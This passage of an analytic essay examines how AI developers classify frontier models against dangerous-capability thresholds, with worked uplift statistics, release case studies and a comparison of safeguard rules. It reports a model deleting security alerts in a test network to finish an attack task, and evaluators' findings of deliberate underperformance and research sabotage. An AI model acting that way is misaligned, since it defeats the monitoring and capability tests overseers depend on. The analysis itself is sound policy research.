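| Google, version 3.1 | Whether the model has reached an alert threshold below the CCL | Google judges how close the model is to the CCL |

### One laboratory trial under three rules

In a 2026 randomised trial with 153 participants, Hong and colleagues measured how much AI models helped novices in a biology laboratory. They estimated that access to a model multiplied the novices' success by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced the novices' success or more than doubled it.

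Suppose a developer needs safeguards for any model with an uplift above 2. This threshold is invented for the example. The same trial leads to different decisions under three rules:

- Act if shown: the developer adds safeguards only if the whole interval lies above 2. The lower end is 0.74, so this rule clears the model.
- Act on the best estimate: the developer adds safeguards if the estimate is above 2. The estimate is 1.4, so this rule also clears the model.
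- Act unless ruled out: the developer adds safeguards unless the whole interval lies below 2. The upper end is 2.62, so the model needs safeguards.

We can estimate how much danger the first two rules allow by assuming that the interval describes a log-normal probability distribution for the true uplift. The natural logarithms of its endpoints, 0.74 and 2.62, are −0.301 and 0.963. Their midpoint is 0.331, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.39 and matches the published estimate. The logarithms are 1.264 apart and a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 1.264 / 3.92 = 0.322. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the midpoint, so the chance that the true uplift exceeds 2 is about 13%.

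Whether a 13% chance justifies safeguards depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *S* be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and *D* the cost of missing a real danger, compared with having had safeguards in place. Precaution has the lower expected cost if

0.131 × *D* > 0.869 × *S*,

which means that *D* must be more than about 6.6 times *S*.

*D* is the cost of an attack multiplied by how much a model above the threshold raises the probability of one. It can therefore be less than 6.6 times the cost of a set of filters, even though a catastrophe would cost far more than that. If an attack would cost a million times as much as the safeguards, and the model raised its probability by one in 10,000, *D* would be 100 times *S* and precaution would be worthwhile. If the model raised the probability by only one in a million, *D* would equal *S* and precaution would not be worthwhile.

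The result also depends heavily on where the developer puts the threshold:

| Threshold | Chance that the uplift exceeds it | Act if shown | Act on the best estimate | Act unless ruled out | Precaution pays if *D* / *S* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 63% | Clear | Safeguards | Safeguards | 0.6 |
| 2 | 13% | Clear | Clear | Safeguards | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0.9% | Clear | Clear | Clear | About 110 |

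Besides the shape of the distribution, the calculation assumes that success in the trial is a fair measure of success with a real weapon, although the two may differ a great deal. It also assumes that the safeguards are fully effective and that all the harm begins at the threshold, although an uplift of 1.9 is hardly safer than one of 2.1. The result applies only to the models that the participants used. If a newer model gave 20% more uplift, the chance of exceeding 2 would rise from 13% to 29%, and precaution would be worthwhile once *D* was about 2.5 times *S*.

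A larger trial could have changed the answer under the third rule. If the estimate had stayed the same and the uncertainty had shrunk with the square root of the number of participants, about 470 people, roughly three times as many as took part, would have brought the upper end of the interval down to 2. But if the true uplift were exactly 2, no trial, however large, could reliably settle the question.

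### Does a rule-out make every strong model dangerous by default?

Critics can object that a rule-out requirement gets harder to meet as models improve. Models reach top scores on quick tests, human trials take too long, and a developer can never prove that it has tried every way of drawing out an ability. Eventually, every strong model might count as dangerous, including those that aren't.

Anthropic's experience with biology tests supports the practical side of this objection. The calculation suggests that a rule-out is possible in principle, because a trial three times as large could have cleared the same model. But it is hard to get the evidence while it still applies to the model people are using. A developer could start recruiting participants before training ends, or estimate from earlier trials how much each new model adds, although the second method requires further assumptions.

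Failing to rule out danger is also sometimes the correct result. If a model really is close to a threshold, good evidence should leave the developer unsure. The fact that every strong model has the same problem is not a good reason to clear such a model, because a risk can be common and still be unacceptable.

The burden of an unnecessary precautionary classification depends on the safeguards it requires. Filters and ordinary security measures can become standard for all strong models, and the classification then adds little burden. The objection is much stronger if the classification would force a company to stop training, because *S* is then much larger and a 13% chance of danger may no longer justify the precaution. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, if a model is found to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified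 adequate safeguards.

Precautionary classifications are also less informative if a developer uses them for every model. Readers cannot tell a model with a 13% chance of being over the threshold from one with a 63% chance if both carry the same label. A developer could avoid this by publishing, with each classification, its estimate of that chance and the result that would lead it to reclassify the model. Governments would then have better grounds for deciding whether to act.

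### Intermediate warning levels

A developer could respond in steps instead of choosing between full safeguards and none. At an early warning level, it might restrict some uses, tighten security and start a deeper assessment. It would add the remaining safeguards if the evidence grew stronger. Anthropic similarly says that, for automated research, it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections.

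Anthropic has used such a level before. Its March 2025 policy had a checkpoint for models that could autonomously complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. If a model fell short of this checkpoint, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out the much higher research thresholds. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to have met or nearly met the ASL-3 security standard, and it would publish an update and begin testing for the full thresholds. The checkpoint was easier to test for than the ability to replace a human researcher, and reaching it had consequences before anyone had to decide whether the model had that ability.

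Anthropic's current recommendations on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, also increase the burden of proof as risk becomes harder to rule out. A developer has to argue for safety once it is plausible that its models could carry out serious sabotage. At first, the argument can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to need further support, such as restrictions on the models' access, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive people.

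Suppose a developer could take a middle step by adding light safeguards that cost a fifth as much as full ones and prevent half of the harm from a missed danger (both fractions are invented). With the biology trial's 13% chance that the model is over the threshold, light safeguards have the lowest expected cost when *D* is between about 2.7 and 10.6 times *S*. Below that range, adding no safeguards is better, and above it, full safeguards are better. A developer unsure whether *D* is four or eight times *S* could therefore choose light safeguards without settling the question.

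A warning level has to be low enough that a model can cross it while the overall risk is still small. METR, for example, thought that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. If a rule allowed only one response, an assessor who believed both things would have to choose between a disruptive false alarm and no action.

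Even with warning levels, the developer bears a burden of proof. It has to decide whether a model has reached the lower level, and that result can be ambiguous too, although a mistake there is usually less serious. The tests for a warning level can also saturate. Once most new models pass the checkpoint on software tasks, the developer can no longer use it to rule out the higher threshold and has to return to the harder assessment.

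A developer might also stay at the warning stage indefinitely, with light safeguards and a series of further studies. To prevent this, its policy could set a deadline of, say, 90 days for ruling out the higher threshold, after which the developer would have to add the full safeguards or stop offering the model. M's assessors could then run a second trial over the summer, and anyone who wanted M on the market without restrictions would have a reason to help them finish it.

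## How developers have classified models they could not clear

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have released several models that they could not show were below a threshold, and have treated those models as over it. In other cases, they concluded that a model had not crossed a threshold, although some of the evidence left room for doubt. Their system cards contain enough detail to compare the two kinds of cases.

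### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the older ASL-2 safeguards. Both decisions depended on whether the model could significantly help people who have basic technical training make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The most direct evidence came from an experiment in which groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported in the models' system card that the average score was 25% without a model, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. It put the uplift at 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for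 Opus 4.

Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side of the line, and all the participants made critical errors. Anthropic still would not clear the model, because 2.53 was too close to 2.8. (Nobody could have reached the upper line in this trial. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 5 would need a score of 125%.)

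Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points for the control and Opus 4 groups and 11 points for the Sonnet 4 group. If these are standard deviations between participants, each group had nine members, and the uncertainty in the uplift is log-normal, the chance that the true uplift was above 2.8 is roughly 29% for Opus 4 and 0.5% for Sonnet 4. If the margins are standard errors instead, the chances are about 43% and 20%, and the trial is a weaker reason to treat the models differently. The Sonnet 4 group also used an early version that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released.

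Anthropic also tested the models on two long virology tasks. A score below 50% would help to rule out the danger, a score above 80% would be positive evidence of it, and a score in between called for further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so neither score helped to rule out the danger. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 on the evidence as a whole, including a report from Deloitte's experts that it performed much like its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experts who tested Opus 4 found substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon.

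Anthropic's plan to add safeguards predated these results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready before the protections became compulsory and to start improving them early. The plan had some evidence behind it, but that evidence came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had made some progress on tests related to biological weapons, and not from Opus 4.

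Anthropic launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and that it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It said its policy allowed this decision because the policy let it err on the side of caution. But the same policy's rule-out requirement left the company little choice once it had failed to clear Opus 4.

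The main change for users was a set of filters, which are separate AI models that monitor Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways round them. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The limit would slow a thief down because the weights are large files.

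### OpenAI's precautionary label in biology

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but would treat it as High as a precaution.

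ChatGPT agent did not score sharply higher than earlier models. It did no better than they did on a virology test. On questions about laboratory protocols, it scored higher than the others but stayed below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks from AI, gave it ten hard questions that required extensive literature searches. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had averaged 1.5. ChatGPT agent also failed to answer the virology questions that o3 usually got wrong.

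Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Since the High threshold concerns novices, this was weak evidence that the model had crossed it.

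OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High because it considered its previous models already "on the cusp" of that level, and argued that several small gains could together take a model over the threshold even if each seemed minor. This is a sound argument against comparing a model only with its immediate predecessor, since a developer that did so could clear every model in a long series of small improvements. The argument doesn't show which step crosses the threshold, so choosing ChatGPT agent was partly a matter of judgement.

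Fortune (2025) reported that a member of OpenAI's staff said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. However, *ChatGPT Agent*, an online commentary on the release, criticised OpenAI for not saying whether it had put in place the security controls that its framework requires at High.

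OpenAI used almost the same words when it classified gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its August 2025 GPT-5 release. By February 2026 the precaution had become its default for new models. It was treating the whole GPT-5 series as High in biology, although its newest models still scored below the median expert on the laboratory protocol questions.

### Three cyber decisions between November and February

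OpenAI's cybersecurity decisions are easier to compare because the company assessed three successive models against the same threshold within a few months. A model reaches that threshold, called High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

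In November 2025 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, was below its High threshold for cybersecurity, but it expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". The model had scored 76% on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 27% for GPT-5 in August. On 10 December, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'". This was a planning assumption and did not classify any particular model, though Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) made it sound like a forecast. OpenAI was still deciding which abilities to restrict and had not yet opened its planned access programme for people who defend computer systems.

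OpenAI also classified the next model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High. By then it was using three tests, one for each skill it had found in past attacks that did severe harm. Professional-level hacking challenges tested whether a model could find and exploit vulnerabilities. CVE-Bench, a public set of flaws in web applications, tested whether it could do so consistently. A simulated network called the Cyber Range tested whether it could carry out an attack from start to finish. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership reviewed the results and decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be rated High. OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, would prevent the large-scale operations that define High.

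GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, passed the company's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI considers passing these "canary thresholds" necessary but not sufficient for a High classification. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High and would add the safeguards.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the newer model succeeded in about three more of 102 attempts. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. Yet OpenAI had based its decision to clear GPT-5.2-Codex on consistency, and its threshold on this test appears to lie between the two scores.

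The improvement was clearer on the simulated network, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine. GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came mostly from four new scenarios, of which it passed two and the earlier models passed none. On the 11 older scenarios, it passed ten, only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts, and completed the task. OpenAI had left that route open by mistake and closed it afterwards, but real networks have such mistakes too.

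Irregular, an outside security company, found a smaller change. The newer model had success rates of 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on avoiding detection, compared with 68%, 75% and 52% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It was therefore clearly better only at network attacks, and the comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran the two models with different software. Neither model solved any challenge in a harder set that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack.

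OpenAI was careful about this uncertainty in the system card, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post. He called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits" High in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Someone who read only the post would think OpenAI had found that the model was over the threshold.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly harmful requests and monitored conversations for signs of an attack. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sent some high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which it considered less capable at cybersecurity. Users who often relied on the riskier abilities had to verify their identity through a new access programme. OpenAI said its staff had worked on these measures for months, and its Safety Advisory Group found them sufficient.

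### Google's alerts

Google DeepMind can also report that a model has set off an alert without reaching a CCL. An early case was Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model built for difficult reasoning. Google reviewed it because it differed exceptionally from earlier models, and published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on 1 August. The Decoder reported that the review found the model may have reached the alert threshold for giving significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with few resources. An alert is itself a sign of uncertainty, and Google was unsure whether the model had reached even that threshold.

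In 2026 Google reported a more definite alert. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity but not the CCL, and Google kept its mitigations active, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it routinely applies safety and security measures during development, before a model reaches a CCL, so a model below the CCL may still have protections. This also makes Google's decisions harder to compare with OpenAI's, because the classification has less effect on which safeguards a Google model gets.

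### Doubts that ended in "not crossed"

To release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to rule out the need for ASL-4. It concluded that Opus 4 was far from the relevant threshold, which was the ability to substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. On automated tests of computational and creative biology, Opus 4 performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could not complete the tasks consistently. Outside experts thought it was unlikely to help specialists much in designing new weapons.

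Anthropic was confident that the model was below this threshold, but it called its work on the threats at this level "still preliminary" and said it might revise them. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It later changed how the levels worked, and in May 2025 its policy still did not publicly specify the ASL-4 safeguards.

OpenAI was similarly definite that GPT-5.3-Codex's ability to improve AI systems was below High, which in this area means equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. The model scored close to GPT-5.2-Codex on tests based on OpenAI's own code and was slightly worse at diagnosing past problems in OpenAI's research.

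Other results in the same evidence make that finding less certain. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose when answering questions about its abilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo did not report that this had affected OpenAI's engineering tests, but any sign of deliberate underperformance weakens the case for ruling out a capability. Apollo also found that the model was much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at sabotaging AI research in a simple simulation, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.66.

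Anthropic's findings on automated AI research relied less on tests. In November 2026, it stated that its newest released model had not met the threshold and that the company itself had. Both statements can be true because the second concerned models Anthropic expected to build.

Anthropic's 2026 findings are not fully comparable with its decision on Opus 4 because its policy had changed. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of the policy. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of that model's system card, the company now puts less emphasis on whether a model is over a threshold and more on the overall risk.

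### The cases side by side

| Date | Model and threshold | Main evidence | Finding | Safeguards for the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 for weapons | Uplift of 2.53 against a line of 2.8; one virology score above 80% | Treated as over | Ready |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, ASL-3 for weapons | Uplift of 1.70; virology scores in the middle zone | Not crossed | Ready |
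| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, ASL-4 for weapons | Similar to its predecessor on automated tests | Not crossed | Not specified |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, High in biology | Small gains over models already near the threshold | Treated as over | Ready against misuse |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, High in cyber | Similar to o3 | Not crossed | Not yet in use |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking, High in biology | No definitive evidence of danger | Treated as over | Already in use |
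| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, weapons | May have reached the alert threshold | Possible alert | Some measures apply before a CCL |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, High in cyber | 76% on hacking challenges | Not crossed | In preparation |
| Winter 2025–26 | GPT-5.2-Codex, High in cyber | Strong scores, too little consistency | Not crossed | In preparation |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber | Passed all three internal tests; mixed outside results | Treated as over | Ready |
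| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, High in AI self-improvement | Similar to its predecessor | Not crossed | Not stated |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber | Reached the alert threshold | CCL not reached | Mitigations active |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's newest released model, AI research | Uncertain assessment | Not met; a day later, met on the basis of expected models | Commitment to pause already dropped |

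### Do available safeguards decide the classification?

One possible explanation is that developers assign a model to the higher risk level when they already have the safeguards for it, and to the lower one when the higher level would be expensive to meet or is undefined. The decisions on Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex fit the first pattern. The ASL-4 decision fits the second, because failing to rule out ASL-4 would have required safeguards that Anthropic had not specified.

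The rival explanation is that the evidence differed. Opus 4 was close to the ASL-3 threshold and seemed far from ASL-4. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three of OpenAI's cyber tests but made no progress on the company's tests of AI research. Most of the cases fit both explanations, because a developer that expects a model to become dangerous will usually start building safeguards, so strong evidence and finished safeguards tend to arrive at about the same time.

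The case of Claude Sonnet 4 helps more in distinguishing the two explanations. Anthropic had built the ASL-3 safeguards by the time it released the model, and the virology tasks had not ruled out the danger. If the availability of safeguards had decided the classification, Anthropic should have classified Sonnet 4 at ASL-3 too. It did not, and Sonnet 4's results were clearly weaker than those of Opus 4. This favours the explanation based on evidence, but not conclusively, because the filters used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests, which was another possible reason not to extend them to a second model.

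The plan for Opus 4, however, suggests that available safeguards played a role. Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model whatever the tests showed, so it did not need strong results to classify the model at the higher level. The results could still have changed how long the safeguards stayed in place, or shown that the model needed stricter ones. The classification of ChatGPT agent also suggests that available safeguards mattered, because the agent's results were only slightly better than those of models that OpenAI had left below High. OpenAI could have described the same evidence as another small improvement that remained below the threshold.

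GPT-5.2-Codex fits the evidence-based explanation least well. OpenAI cleared it because its performance was not consistent enough, while the company was still preparing the cyber safeguards. OpenAI gave its successor a higher classification once the safeguards were ready, after the score on the consistency test rose by three points. This timing is what one would expect if the safeguards' readiness influenced the decision. But the successor also did much better on the simulated network, where it passed two new scenarios that no earlier model had passed. OpenAI had also said publicly that it expected to cross the threshold soon, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to avoid the classification.

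In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. This is the best evidence against the second half of the hypothesis, because OpenAI chose the higher classification despite the added burden of Critical's requirements during development.

Anthropic's November finding on AI research is harder to interpret. The company did not say it had met the threshold until after version 3.0 of its policy had removed the commitment to pause if the required safeguards were not in place. That is consistent with the hypothesis, since the finding could no longer trigger that commitment. But the company's models had also improved in those nine months, and METR estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably.

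The two halves of the hypothesis also deserve different judgements. A developer can reasonably act on weaker evidence when its safeguards are ready, because the loss from a needless precaution, *S* in the earlier calculation, is then smaller. With the filters already built, *S* consists mainly of running costs and blocked harmless requests. At a 29% chance that Opus 4 was over the threshold, precaution would be justified if the loss from a missed danger were more than about 2.4 times *S*.

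High costs can also be a reason not to add safeguards, but they are not evidence of what a model can do. A developer that finds the next level too expensive should state that it is accepting the risk. If it instead reports that the model has not crossed the threshold, readers will mistake a decision about cost for a measurement. None of these cases proves that a developer has done this, though the suspicion is easiest to understand for GPT-5.2-Codex.

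A clearer test would need a model with results as strong as those of GPT-5.3-Codex, at a company that had not finished its safeguards. If the company released the model as "not crossed", that would strongly support the hypothesis. Outsiders may never see the opposite outcome, because a developer that quietly holds such a model back until the safeguards are ready will eventually publish a system card much like the one for GPT-5.3-Codex. The developer could make the difference visible by publishing its test thresholds before it runs the tests and by disclosing the date its safeguards became ready.

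## When the required safeguards are not ready

In the earlier case, model M is over its threshold and a tester gets past its filters on 5 June, five days before the planned release. This section also assumes that the engineers expect a proper repair to take ten weeks.

A policy can prescribe four responses: hold the release, restrict use inside the company, halt training, or continue under interim measures. Holding the release protects only against misuse by outside users. Restricting internal use helps most when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, for example if it might sabotage the code it writes for researchers. Halting training prevents the developer from building a more dangerous model but does not make the existing one less capable. Interim measures let the developer continue with cruder protections.

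The right response depends partly on which safeguard is missing. If the filters are broken, a developer has good reason to delay a release but little reason to stop training, since the public cannot use a model that is still in training. Weak security is a stronger reason to stop training, because more capable models are more attractive targets for theft.

### OpenAI's rules at High and Critical

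Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the duties at High vary by subject. In biology, OpenAI needs security controls for the model, and safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment before its own staff use the model on a large scale. In AI self-improvement, the specific duties at High cover only security. M is a biological case, so OpenAI could not release it on 10 June, but staff could keep using and training it as long as the security controls were in place.

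The Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards from a report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the measures against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest stronger ones or different terms of release. For M, it might suggest release only to vetted laboratories. OpenAI counts restricted access as a safeguard if it can argue that the people who get the model will not misuse it.

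At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A company can specify a safeguard by writing it down, so this rule alone would let training resume once a document existed. But the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Read together, the two rules mean that OpenAI must stop until it has a standard and may then continue only with safeguards that meet it. When OpenAI adopted the framework in April 2025 it had no such standard, and it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. (It did pause parts of its training in August and September 2026.)

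The framework is less strict about safeguards that fail after release. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether they are sufficient. It does not commit to withdrawing the model in the meantime. If M's tester had found the weakness on 15 June instead of 5 June, the public could have kept using M during the review.

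### Anthropic's interim measures

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which lapsed in February 2026, had more detailed rules for this situation. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place at once, the company had to bring the interim risk down to acceptable levels promptly. It had three ways of doing so:

- Interim measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve measures that were faster or simpler than the standard but gave "the same level of assurance". Anthropic's examples included blocking responses, switching to a less capable model for one subject, and moving the weights to an isolated network.
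- Stronger restrictions. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold instead. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
- A pause in training. Until it met the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would not train models as capable as the one that needed it, or more capable. It would monitor models during training and stop any that caught up.

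A crude enough measure can be quick to put in place and still give as much assurance as a standard that takes months to meet. For example, the developer could release M on 10 June and have it refuse every question about biology, which would deny answers to attackers but also to students and doctors. The ten weeks of engineering would then make M more useful without making it safer. Anthropic planned to choose the measure that changed its customers' experience least among those that were safe enough.

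"The same level of assurance" is a stricter test than "acceptable". Suppose the proper filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a temporary version stops 80%. The temporary version then lets through four times as many. A developer might call that acceptable for a short time, but it could not say that both versions give the same level of assurance. Because Anthropic set no limit on how long interim measures could last, it mattered a lot which test it applied.

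The training pause was also narrower than many descriptions suggest. Anthropic stated in a footnote that it could continue training if it met the security standard, even if it did not meet the deployment standard. Under this rule, M's broken filters would not have stopped training.

### Google, Meta and xAI

For misuse risks, Google requires sufficient safeguards only before releasing a model outside the company. If a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL) for automating AI research, Google also requires them before high-risk uses inside the company. Neither requirement applies to further training.

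Google's security condition applies to further training, but Google can meet it without reaching the security level it recommends. It may judge its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers use for similar models, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments.

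Meta's 2025 framework is closer to OpenAI's. At its High level, Meta withholds the model from release and limits access to a core research team while it works on safeguards. At its Critical level, which applies if Meta cannot mitigate the risk, Meta stops development. xAI's 2025 framework provides for a temporary shutdown if keeping a system running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. This rule covers emergencies with systems already running, so it would not settle what to do about M before its release.

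| Policy | Release | Use inside the company | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | Stop | Continue, with security controls | Continue, with security controls |
| OpenAI, High in cyber | Stop | Stop large-scale use if safeguards against misalignment are missing | Continue, with security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Stop | Safeguards required during development | Halt until OpenAI has specified a standard, then continue only with safeguards |
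| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Interim measures, or withdraw the model | Access controls and monitoring | Pause for equally capable models if security is missing |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Delay only in narrow cases that depend on competitors | No general duty to stop | No general duty to stop |
| Google, misuse | Stop | Continue, if security is adequate | Continue, if security is adequate |
| Google, AI research | Stop | Stop high-risk uses | Continue, if security is adequate |

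### How safe is "sufficiently" safe?

Most of these rules depend on an undefined word. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not state what probability of such harm is acceptable.

Suppose safeguards cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, so expected deaths fall from five a year to 0.5. One adviser might consider that reduction sufficient, while another might want to wait because a further month of work would halve the remaining risk. The word "minimize" in the framework seems to support waiting, but "sufficiently" allows the company to stop work on safeguards sooner, and the framework doesn't specify how much reduction is enough.

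The figures would also be uncertain. Suppose testers make 200 serious attempts to get past M's repaired filters and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 78% chance of getting through at least once. If monitoring staff ban the attacker after ten attempts, the chance drops to about 14%, unless the attacker can open new accounts.

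A pass mark for the filters alone would therefore be misleading. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not setting one in version 2.2, saying that the right mark depended on other things, such as how well it monitored users and how fast it could respond to a successful attack. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also wants mitigations to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", so the benefits of going ahead can influence how much risk it accepts.

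Some judgement is unavoidable, but a developer can do much of the judging before a release date is close. OpenAI already identifies a way to measure each safeguard and a threshold for its effectiveness. If it published those thresholds before testing, outsiders could see whether it had met or changed them.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

A developer can also lower the requirement. Suppose a rival releases a model as capable as M with hardly any filters. People planning an attack can use the rival's model, so holding M back protects the public less than before. OpenAI's competitor clause allows the company to reduce its required safeguards in such a case, under four conditions.

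OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" that another developer has created or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. This is easiest if the rival has published the weights, because anyone can then test the model. If the rival offers the model only through its own service, outsiders can test the filters but cannot see how well the company monitors users. If the rival uses the model only internally, outsiders can see almost nothing. The clause does not require OpenAI to show its evidence to an independent judge.

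OpenAI may reduce its safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Suppose the rival's model has raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 2%, and M without filters would add 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI might reasonably call that increase too small to matter. But if ten developers each add 0.1 points for the same reason, together they add one percentage point, as much as the rival did.

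OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. This lets outsiders object and may embarrass the company, but the clause does not require advance notice.

Finally, OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and OpenAI must share information to support that claim. This prevents a race in which each developer's safeguards are weaker than the last's, but the minimum can be very low. If the rival's filters stop 20% of dangerous requests, a developer could weaken its own from 95% to 25% and still meet this condition. The main limit on weakening safeguards is therefore the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

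Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decision outside the competitor clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other developers' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak filters could therefore help OpenAI's own filters pass without a formal reduction in requirements, which OpenAI would have to announce.

Google does something similar in its ordinary assessments. If other public models are as capable as its model and have few protections, it considers the extra risk from releasing its own likely to be low. It does not commit to announcing when it has decided a case on this basis.

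Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy put its competitor clause in a footnote. The clause could apply before a rival had crossed a threshold, if the rival was about to do so without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government, but it did not promise to remain safer than the rival. The acknowledgment would have been more alarming than the announcement OpenAI requires of itself.

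### The May 2025 amendment

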